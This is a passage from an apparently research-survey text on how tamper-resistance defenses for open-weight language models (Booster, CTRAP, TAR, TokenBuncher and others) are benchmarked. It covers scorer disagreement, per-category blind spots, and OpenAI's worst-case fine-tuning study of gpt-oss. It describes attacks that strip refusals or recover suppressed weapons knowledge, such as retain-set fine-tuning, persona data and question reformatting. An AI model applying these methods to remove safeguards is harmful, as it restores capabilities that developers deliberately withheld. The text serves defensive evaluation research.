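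By the classifier's scores, CTRAP was the best of the four older defenses on HarmBench and the worst on StrongREJECT, where its harmfulness score was slightly higher than the undefended model's. Its lead over Booster on HarmBench is small enough to be chance with 400 prompts, but its 14-point deficit on StrongREJECT is too large to be chance. Researchers who used only HarmBench could reasonably have reported that CTRAP removed more than a quarter of the harm, while those who used only StrongREJECT would have found no benefit.

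The defenses rank differently again on WMDP-evil. Booster had the lowest accuracy of the four older defenses in all 12 combinations of model and attack, but on HarmBench it had the lowest classifier score in only two of them. Both results could be right, because WMDP-evil measures whether specialist answers are correct, while HarmBench measures compliance.

In other papers, the ranking of the defenses changes less between test sets. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning with two defenses, Vaccine and Lisa, the second of which returns to safety examples during the customer's training. They mixed BeaverTails examples into seven ordinary tasks and tested the models on AdvBench and HEx-PHI. With Alpaca as the ordinary task and 30% harmful data, Lisa's attack success rate on AdvBench was 18.6%, compared with 38.5% for both Vaccine and the undefended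 model. On HEx-PHI, where GPT-4o-mini graded the answers from 1 to 5, Lisa scored 2.01, Vaccine 3.28 and the undefended model 3.53.

Lisa performed best on both AdvBench and HEx-PHI, even though the prompts and the scoring method changed together. This agreement is more informative than a reversal would have been, because a reversal could have come from either change. When the training data contained no harmful examples, Lisa did worse than the other two methods, with an attack success rate as high as 39%, compared with 12% to 25% for the others. In these experiments, the amount of harmful training data affected the ranking more than the choice of benchmark did.

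An and colleagues also found that four methods ranked in the same order on HEx-PHI and BeaverTails in each of three models, with DR-SFT the best and undefended fine-tuning the worst. But the size of the benefit varied greatly. On Gemma, Lisa lowered the HEx-PHI score from 91.5% to 28.7% but the BeaverTails score only from 64.5% to 60.8%. A customer deciding whether to use Lisa could draw opposite conclusions from those two results. The attack data changed along with the test questions, so the questions may not explain the difference.

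TamperBench has the broadest comparison of prompt sets. Hossain, Kowal and their coauthors tampered with 21 open models in nine ways and measured the increase in harm on four benchmarks. Increases on StrongREJECT correlated at 0.71 with those on JailbreakBench, 0.66 with those on SafetyGap and 0.54 with those on HEx-PHI, the 2023 policy benchmark. The researchers take these correlations as support for reporting only StrongREJECT.

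To see what these correlations mean for a ranking, suppose that the increases on two benchmarks follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*. The chance that two randomly chosen attacked models come out in the same order on both is then

P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

This gives about 75% for a correlation of 0.71 and 68% for 0.54, compared with 50% by chance. One benchmark can therefore distinguish a model that an attack has badly damaged from one that mostly withstood it, but it doesn't reliably predict how two similar defenses will rank on another benchmark. Part of the disagreement may also come from scoring, since benchmarks usually have their own scoring methods.

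Small differences in rank between defenses may be unreliable even on a single prompt set. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprising variance in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. If repeating an experiment can reverse the ranking of two defenses, a reversal between two prompt sets may have nothing to do with the prompts. This is hard to check from published results, because over 60% of the 24 recent defenses surveyed in the SafeTuneBed paper used a combination of datasets that no other defense had used.

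### How much of the change comes from the scorer

Replacing BeaverTails questions with another set often means replacing the scorer as well. Let H(Q, S) be a model's harmful score on question set Q according to scorer S. When an experimenter switches from Q₁ and S₁ to Q₂ and S₂, the total change in the score is

H(Q₂, S₂) − H(Q₁, S₁) = [H(Q₂, S₁) − H(Q₁, S₁)] + [H(Q₂, S₂) − H(Q₂, S₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the questions, and the second is the effect of changing the scorer. Separating them requires H(Q₂, S₁), the score that the old scorer gives to the new answers. This takes little extra work, because the old scorer can run on saved answers and the model doesn't have to be attacked or questioned again. But the old scorer may judge the new answers badly, so the first bracket isn't a pure measure of the model's behavior either.

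The results from Feng and colleagues show that the choice of scorer can greatly change the measured difference between prompt sets. After the reinforcement-learning attack on Qwen2.5-7B, the BeaverTails classifier marked 45% of HarmBench answers and 79% of StrongREJECT answers as unsafe. The language model's average scores for the same two sets of answers were nearly equal, at 9.00 and 9.07.

The two scorers must have disagreed about many of the HarmBench answers. If the language model's scale runs from 0 to 10, an average of 9.00 means that at least 80% of the answers scored 5 or more. The classifier marked only 45% as unsafe. If a score of 5 or more counts as harmful, the scorers disagreed about at least 35% of the answers.

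The classifier is probably the less reliable of the two, because it was trained on BeaverTails questions and answers. For example, HarmBench contains requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which don't fit any of the 14 BeaverTails categories, so the classifier could label an answer "safe" even if the model fully complied. The language model could equally have scored the answers too harshly. It gave the unattacked Qwen an average of 4.20 on HarmBench, where the classifier flagged fewer than 8% of the answers. Human labels for a sample of the answers would help to settle which scorer was more accurate.

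The choice of scorer also affects whether the two prompt sets agree about which defense is best. For each of the 12 combinations of model and attack in the TokenBuncher comparison, one can find the best of the four older defenses on HarmBench and on StrongREJECT:

| Scorer | Both prompt sets pick the same defense | Tie | They pick different ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails classifier | 2 | 1 | 9 |
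| Llama-3.1-70B | 9 | 0 | 3 |

Random choices among four defenses would agree in about 3 of 12 cases, so the classifier's agreement is no better than chance. The 12 cases aren't independent, since each defended model appears four times, and some of the differences between defenses are tiny. Much of the apparent reversal also disappears when a different scorer grades the same answers, so the classifier's scores don't establish that defenses behave very differently on HarmBench and StrongREJECT. For example, the language model ranked CTRAP behind Booster and SEAM on both prompt sets for Ministral.

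Scorers that search for particular phrases can also misclassify responses. The list that Wang and colleagues used to recognize refusals includes "illegal", "unethical" and "As an". A model that gives full instructions and then warns that they are illegal would count as having refused. Incoherent text would count as a successful attack if it contained none of the phrases. If one prompt set draws more warnings than another, the warnings alone will lower its score.

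Akram and colleagues found that a count of harmful words could move in the wrong direction. For their combination of Vaccine and Booster, an attack cut the share of refusals from 100% to 20%, but the keyword harm score improved from 24 to 20. A proper refusal can contain more of the listed words than a harmful answer because refusals often name the harm requested. Their other measures also favored different defenses. The combined defense scored safest on OpenAI's moderation tool, while Booster alone had the most refusals. Both results are uncertain because the test had only ten questions.

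Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, did the opposite of Feng and colleagues by keeping BeaverTails as the source of the test prompts and replacing the scorer. The new scorer, a model trained for StrongREJECT, rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer is for the harmful request. They applied six defenses, including Vaccine, Booster and CTRAP, to each of four models. They then attacked the defended models by fine-tuning them on 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples for three passes over the data, at three learning rates.

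In all 72 runs, the defended model's harmfulness score was higher at the end than at the start, by 0.372 on average. With Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528. One defense, VAA, kept the score below 0.07 throughout training on one of the four models, but that defended model was less capable than the undefended one from the start.

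Zloczower and colleagues found serious failures with familiar prompts and a scorer other than the BeaverTails classifier, just by training for longer. Unfamiliar test prompts and the BeaverTails classifier therefore aren't needed to explain why Booster and CTRAP also did badly in TokenBuncher's comparison. The strength of the attack probably matters more for these defenses than the choice of questions. However, the two papers used different attacks, so their results can't be combined to estimate the effect of changing the prompts. That would require giving the BeaverTails questions and the outside questions to the same attacked models, and running both scorers on all the answers.

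### What an average over categories can hide

A harmful score is an average over different kinds of harm. If category *c* makes up a share w_c of the test prompts and the model gives unsafe answers to a fraction h_c of them, the overall score is

H = Σ w_c · h_c

Suppose a test has 14 equally large categories, and a model answers every question in one category but refuses all the rest. Its score is 1/14, or 7.1%, which is lower than the 8.3% Booster scored in its main test on BeaverTails. If the categories in that test had been equally large, Booster could have scored 8.3% by failing at that rate in every category, or by failing completely in one and about 1.2% of the time in each of the other 13. An attacker interested in the undefended category would find the second model much more useful.

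A total failure in one category adds less to the score if that category is rare. When a category supplies only 1% of the prompts, the model could answer all of them and add just one point. Experimenters can avoid this by sampling evenly across categories, but an even sample reveals a weak category only if they also report each category's score. Zloczower and colleagues balanced their 1,000 BeaverTails prompts by category and reported the average over the whole set.

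The best result from Wang and colleagues also leaves unclear how the failures are distributed across categories. A rate of 3.64% on 275 questions means the model failed to refuse 10 of them. The test has 25 questions in each of its 11 categories, so all 10 failures could be in one category, giving it a failure rate of 40%, or they could be spread across ten categories, with one in each.

Separate scores bring a new difficulty, because each of them depends on far fewer prompts. Even a perfect result in a category leaves considerable room for harm. If the model gives no unsafe answers to *n* randomly chosen prompts, the highest true rate that is still compatible with this result, at one-sided 95% confidence, is

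upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Prompts without an unsafe answer | True rate could still be as high as | Where a group of this size occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | The whole test that Akram and colleagues used |
| 25 | 11.3% | One category in the HEx-PHI test of Wang and colleagues |
| 30 | 9.5% | One category in the original HEx-PHI |
| 50 | 5.8% | One of 14 equal categories in a 700-question test |
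| 300 | 1.0% | None of the prompt sets here, for a single category |

These bounds apply to one category at a time. A simple correction, replacing 0.05 with 0.05/11, gives bounds that hold for all 11 HEx-PHI categories at once with 95% confidence. It raises the bound for 30 clean answers in every category from 9.5% to about 16%. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent draws from the kind of harm being tested, so thirty rewordings of the same few requests would provide less information than thirty separate requests.

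With few questions per category, a defense can also appear to have a weak category when it has none. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 8% of questions in each of 14 categories, and a researcher tests it on 50 questions from each. In nearly four out of five such tests, at least one category will show a rate of 14% or more by chance. A researcher who finds a weak category this way should confirm it with fresh questions from the same category before treating it as a gap in the defense. By the single-category standard, showing that the true rate is at most about 1% in each of the 14 categories would take about 4,200 questions in all, with no unsafe answers.

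## Harmful domains that the attacker chooses

Dataset builders need a list of harms to collect test questions, so even a test with thousands of questions in every category covers only the harms on that list. An attacker starts from something they want done, which may not be on the list, and may train the model for that purpose alone.

### Goals that no category describes

The common test sets reflect their sources, which are mainly provocative conversations with a model and companies' usage policies. Someone who wants to break into a particular company's network has a goal that loosely fits the category "crime", but they would ask about a long series of technical steps. A security consultant might ask about many of the same steps, and none of the requests need resemble a BeaverTails question.

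The training data may not look harmful either. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) distinguish training that removes a model's refusals from training that makes it more skilled in a dangerous field. They point out that the extra skill could be a by-product of fine-tuning for general science or cybersecurity. Ordinary security exercises may contain nothing that a safety-trained model would refuse. A defense trained on harmful questions and answers is unlikely to resist such data.

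*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), concerns models that learn from biological data. Developers can filter dangerous material out of that data, but the researchers found that harmful knowledge may persist in a model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. These models don't hold conversations, so they can't be tested with harmful questions in English, and the researchers built a separate evaluation, BioRiskEval.

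### Willingness to answer and ability to help

For a model that does answer questions, the help an attacker gets depends on two quantities:

share of requests that get useful help = *c* × *a*

Here *c* is the share of requests that the model answers instead of refusing, and *a* is the share of those answers that are good enough to use. Refusal training lowers *c* but doesn't remove the knowledge behind *a*, so an attack that restores *c* gives the attacker whatever ability the model already had.

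BeaverTails-style questions mostly measure *c*. Almost any fluent model can say something usable about picking pockets, and Alpaca-7B, a weak early model, wrote the dataset's answers. The scorer classifies answers as safe or unsafe, but doesn't check whether they are correct or would work. This may not matter much for everyday harms, but for a task that needs expert knowledge, *c* could be close to 1 while *a* is close to 0.

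Making a model compliant also costs less than raising its ability. Feng and colleagues needed less than two hours of GPU time for each attack that made a model compliant. Wallace and colleagues assumed a computing budget of millions of dollars when estimating how far a skilled adversary could raise a model's ability. Most attackers can therefore afford to remove refusals, but only a few could afford a serious attempt to add expertise.

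### TAR before and after an attack

TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) is a defense that targets a model's ability to help with one kind of harm. Rishub Tamirisa and others introduced it in 2024, mainly to keep weapons-related knowledge out of reach after a model's release. Training first scrambles the model's internal representations of text in a "forget set" on the dangerous subject, while trying to preserve its performance on a separate "retain set". The developer then simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the knowledge stays unavailable after them.

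The usual test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives about 25% accuracy. TAR reduced the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on the biology questions to about that level.

Qi and colleagues also ran other tests on the two released biology versions of TAR, without attacking them first. These included SORRY-Bench, which, like HEx-PHI, consists of harmful requests that a model should refuse; MMLU, which tests general knowledge; and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems.

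| Test, before any attack | No defense | TAR, version 1 | TAR, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI, harmful answers | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful answers | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| MMLU, accuracy | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |

The defended models answered general harmful requests more often than the model without the defense. Version 1 gave about seven times as many harmful answers on HEx-PHI, and version 2 more than four times as many. The models with the weapons safeguard would therefore have been less likely to refuse a request for help with fraud. Qi and colleagues suggest that building the defense made the model forget some of its refusal training, as ordinary fine-tuning can. WMDP accuracy can't reveal this, because it measures knowledge of a few technical subjects, mostly with questions a model wouldn't refuse.

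The extra answers may not have been very useful, though. The low mathematics scores came largely from nonsensical output, and a model in that state might also give poor advice about fraud. HEx-PHI and SORRY-Bench show that *c* went up, while the other tests suggest that *a* went down, so the net change in danger is unclear. TAR's developers also didn't offer these versions as a defense of general refusals. They built a separate version for that and reported only a marginal benefit.

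TAR was also less secure inside its own domain than it first appeared. When Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on version 2 with different random seeds, the best run of each raised accuracy on the biology questions to over 60%, close to the level before the defense. Version 1's accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% without any attack when they put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers instead of checking which answer letter had the highest probability.

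They then fine-tuned version 2 on the retain set, the text that the defense was supposed to leave alone. Accuracy on the biology questions largely recovered. If TAR had erased the knowledge, training on text without that knowledge shouldn't have brought it back, so the defense had probably only suppressed it. However, TAR's developers had found many biology-related items in version 1's retain set and removed them for version 2. If the attack used a copy that still contained those items, some of its text was close to the protected subject, which may weaken this inference.

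RepNoise failed a similar test. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples largely restored the model's readiness to answer harmful questions. This happened both with examples that gave the model a new persona and with ordinary instructions that earlier research had found to weaken refusals. An attacker therefore may not need any data from the domain they are targeting.

TAR also degraded answers to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues asked 100 basic questions, such as what microbiology is, and checked the fluency of the answers using perplexity, which is higher when a text is less probable under a language model. Perplexity was 3.8 without the defense, 5.0 with version 1 and 16.4 with version 2. Version 2 withstood the change to chat format better than version 1, but it garbled the answers to many of the basic questions.

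### Harmful questions that need expertise

WMDP measures only knowledge, and BeaverTails measures mostly refusals. Feng and colleagues created WMDP-evil to test both at once. They first had a language model rewrite each WMDP question to give the asker an openly malicious purpose without changing the correct answer. A second rewrite made the questions more clearly violate OpenAI's content moderation categories. They then discarded every question that OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag. To score well, a model must answer rather than refuse, and must pick the correct one of four options.

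The next table gives accuracy on WMDP-evil, averaged over the four reinforcement-learning attacks in the TokenBuncher experiments. Lower is better for the defender.

| Defense | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before any attack | 16.5% | 15.0% | 14.6% |
| None | 50.8% | 64.5% | 46.5% |
| RepNoise | 42.0% | 62.6% | 44.0% |
| SEAM | 34.7% | 52.3% | 41.4% |
| CTRAP | 37.5% | 50.0% | 36.3% |
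| Booster | 18.9% | 38.5% | 31.8% |
| TokenBuncher | 7.2% | 7.0% | 8.6% |

The older defenses all lowered the average, but RepNoise barely lowered it on the two larger models. Part of Booster's lead may come from damage to the model, because Booster cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 57% to 44% before any attack. Damage can't fully explain the lead, because CTRAP cut the same score to 28%, yet the attacked model still answered half of the WMDP-evil questions correctly.

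Scores below 25% need some care. A willing model with no relevant knowledge would get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If a model does at least as well as chance on the questions it answers, then *a* is at least 0.25, and its accuracy sets a limit on *c*:

*c* ≤ accuracy / 0.25

Qwen2.5-7B's score of 15% before any attack means that it answered at most 60% of the questions. With TokenBuncher, the attacked model gave a usable answer to at most 28%. These low scores therefore reflect refusals or garbled output and do not show whether the model still has the knowledge.

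An experiment with TokenBuncher shows how much a compliance test can miss. Feng and colleagues attacked a version without the added noise, the part of the method that makes an attacked model produce gibberish. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 1.25% on HarmBench and 2.24% on StrongREJECT, so by either test the defense had worked almost perfectly. But the same model answered 46.7% of WMDP-evil questions correctly. Adding the noise reduced this to 8.0% and changed the other two scores by less than two points.

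It isn't clear why a model that refused nearly everything on HarmBench answered so many malicious specialist questions. The defense was trained on questions from BeaverTails, and the multiple-choice format of WMDP-evil may have been enough to make its questions too different for the defense to recognize. If so, an attacker would only have to change the form of a question to get past the defense. Asking the same specialist questions without the answer options would help separate the effect of the format from the effect of the subject.

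WMDP-evil also has limits. It tests whether a model can choose the right option, which is much easier than guiding someone through a difficult procedure, and a language model invented the malicious purposes in it. Feng and colleagues call it a preliminary attempt and want a broader benchmark that measures whether a model can carry out complex dangerous tasks and is still suitable for public release, though these two aims conflict.

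### How developers test for the worst case

Companies that release model weights tend to choose domains by how severe the harm could be, whereas academic researchers often use the harmful data that is available. The most detailed published example is the OpenAI study by Wallace and colleagues, conducted before the company released its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025.

OpenAI's internal risk framework tracked three areas: biology, cybersecurity, and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Wallace and colleagues chose biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from the framework's "High" threshold there and a little more fine-tuning was unlikely to change that. Acting as the attacker, they removed the model's refusals and then trained it to be as capable as possible in both fields.

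Removing the refusals brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero without reducing the model's general abilities. In a typical defense paper, the experiment would end there and the attack would count as a complete success. OpenAI removed the refusals only as preparation for testing what the compliant model could do.

Malicious fine-tuning raised scores much more on the biology test than on the cybersecurity tests. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the fine-tuning it passed the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Refusals had hidden much of the danger in that test. On the cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss had never refused. Further training improved its results on professional-level hacking exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and no model solved any of the simulated networks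 without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

They tried to use test questions that the model hadn't seen. For one biology test, PhD scientists wrote out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that weren't online, then added questions about what might go wrong. This produced 52 procedures with three questions each, and twelve experts supplied a human baseline. In cybersecurity, they trained the model on easier exercises and tested it on professional ones only at the end, with websites that contained solutions blocked. Randomly splitting BeaverTails does much less to keep familiar questions out of the test set.

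Success had two meanings in this study. One was absolute: whether the attacked model came near the High threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. For this, Wallace and colleagues used human experts and OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below the threshold. The other was relative to what attackers could already download:

added risk ≈ ability of the attacked new model − ability of the best existing open model

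The attacked gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of the internal biology tests and about the same on a set of external ones. It generally scored highest among the open models, but usually by a small margin. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either area. The results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

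The comparison with other open models probably overstates the added risk, because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune those models in the same way. But they acknowledge that a relative measure can miss risk that builds up over successive releases. If ten releases in a row each add two points, none adds much risk, but attackers end up with a model that is 20 points better. Wallace and colleagues also warn that most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for the real tasks, and that they may not have measured every area of harm. Their finding applies to one model from 2025. They wrote that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at the same pace.

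Few other developers seem to have published anything similar. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no tampering tests in the technical reports for most leading open-weight models. As of August 2026, it named gpt-oss as the only one whose developer was known to have reported adversarial fine-tuning before release, though later releases may have changed that. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) says such tests should be a necessary step before release. It asks developers to consider the full range of modified models that others might make from theirs, because ordinary testing of the released version gives only a lower bound on the possible harm.

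Developers can also measure ability by watching people use a model. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 people without specialist knowledge used a model to help them write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and a panel of 67 experts graded the plans. This method measures something much closer to an attacker's goal than a harmful score does, but nobody carried out the plans, and the study didn't include an attacker who fine-tunes the model.

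Familiar test questions can be a problem even here. After the first round, the developer trained the model on data aimed at the weaknesses that the experts had found. In a second round with the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is good evidence that the known weaknesses were fixed, but weaker evidence about plans that nobody in the first round had thought of.

### Fixed attacks and free choices

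An attacker who can choose the domain can usually choose the rest of the attack too. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys 15 defenses, including RepNoise, Booster, TAR, CTRAP and SEAM, and finds that the claims of robustness rest on fixed attacks. Experimenters normally fine-tune the defended model with a fixed procedure, amount of data and range of settings, as if the attacker knew nothing about the defense. Attacks adapted to the defenses defeated every defense tested in the paper.

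The survey counts an attack as successful only if the resulting model is both harmful and still capable. This is the same distinction as between *c* and *a*. Three of the 15 defenses, including CTRAP and SEAM, rely on this distinction because they try to leave the attacker with a model that is no longer capable. The harmful score alone is not a fair measure of these defenses, since such a model might still give answers that a classifier marks as unsafe.

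The choice of domain matters most for a defense that has survived strong attacks on familiar questions, because a developer might then be tempted to rely on it in other domains. It hardly matters if an attacker can already break the defense on familiar questions.

### The case for a narrow defense

A defense can be useful without covering every domain, provided that its developers state which domains it covers. A company that worries mainly about biological weapons could reasonably accept a safeguard for that subject alone, even if an attacker could still make the model explain how to shoplift. Harms differ greatly in severity, and a harmful score that counts every unsafe answer equally doesn't reflect the difference.

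Filtering a model's original training text is perhaps the best current example. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), removing text about biological hazards made one model more than ten times as resistant to learning hazardous biological capabilities through fine-tuning as methods applied after the original training did. Outside testers found that the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods, which include TAR, withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, although TAR's developers had claimed resistance for up to 5,000. Filtering also happens before a model learns to refuse, so it is less likely to damage the model's refusals.

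Filtering doesn't always have a visible effect. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved the data from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but no such reduction in biology data. Once both models had lost their refusals, they performed about equally well on the biology tests. The effect probably depends on how thorough the filtering is and on the subject, because a capable model may be able to work out some of what it never read.

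TAR's narrow aim was therefore reasonable. Its problems were that simple attacks recovered the knowledge it was meant to protect, and that it made the model more likely to answer harmful requests on other subjects. Strong attacks within the declared domain take a lot of work to run well, but checking the model's refusals outside it takes little. Putting the 330 original HEx-PHI questions to a model before and after adding a defense requires no fine-tuning, and would have shown TAR's effect on refusals before release.
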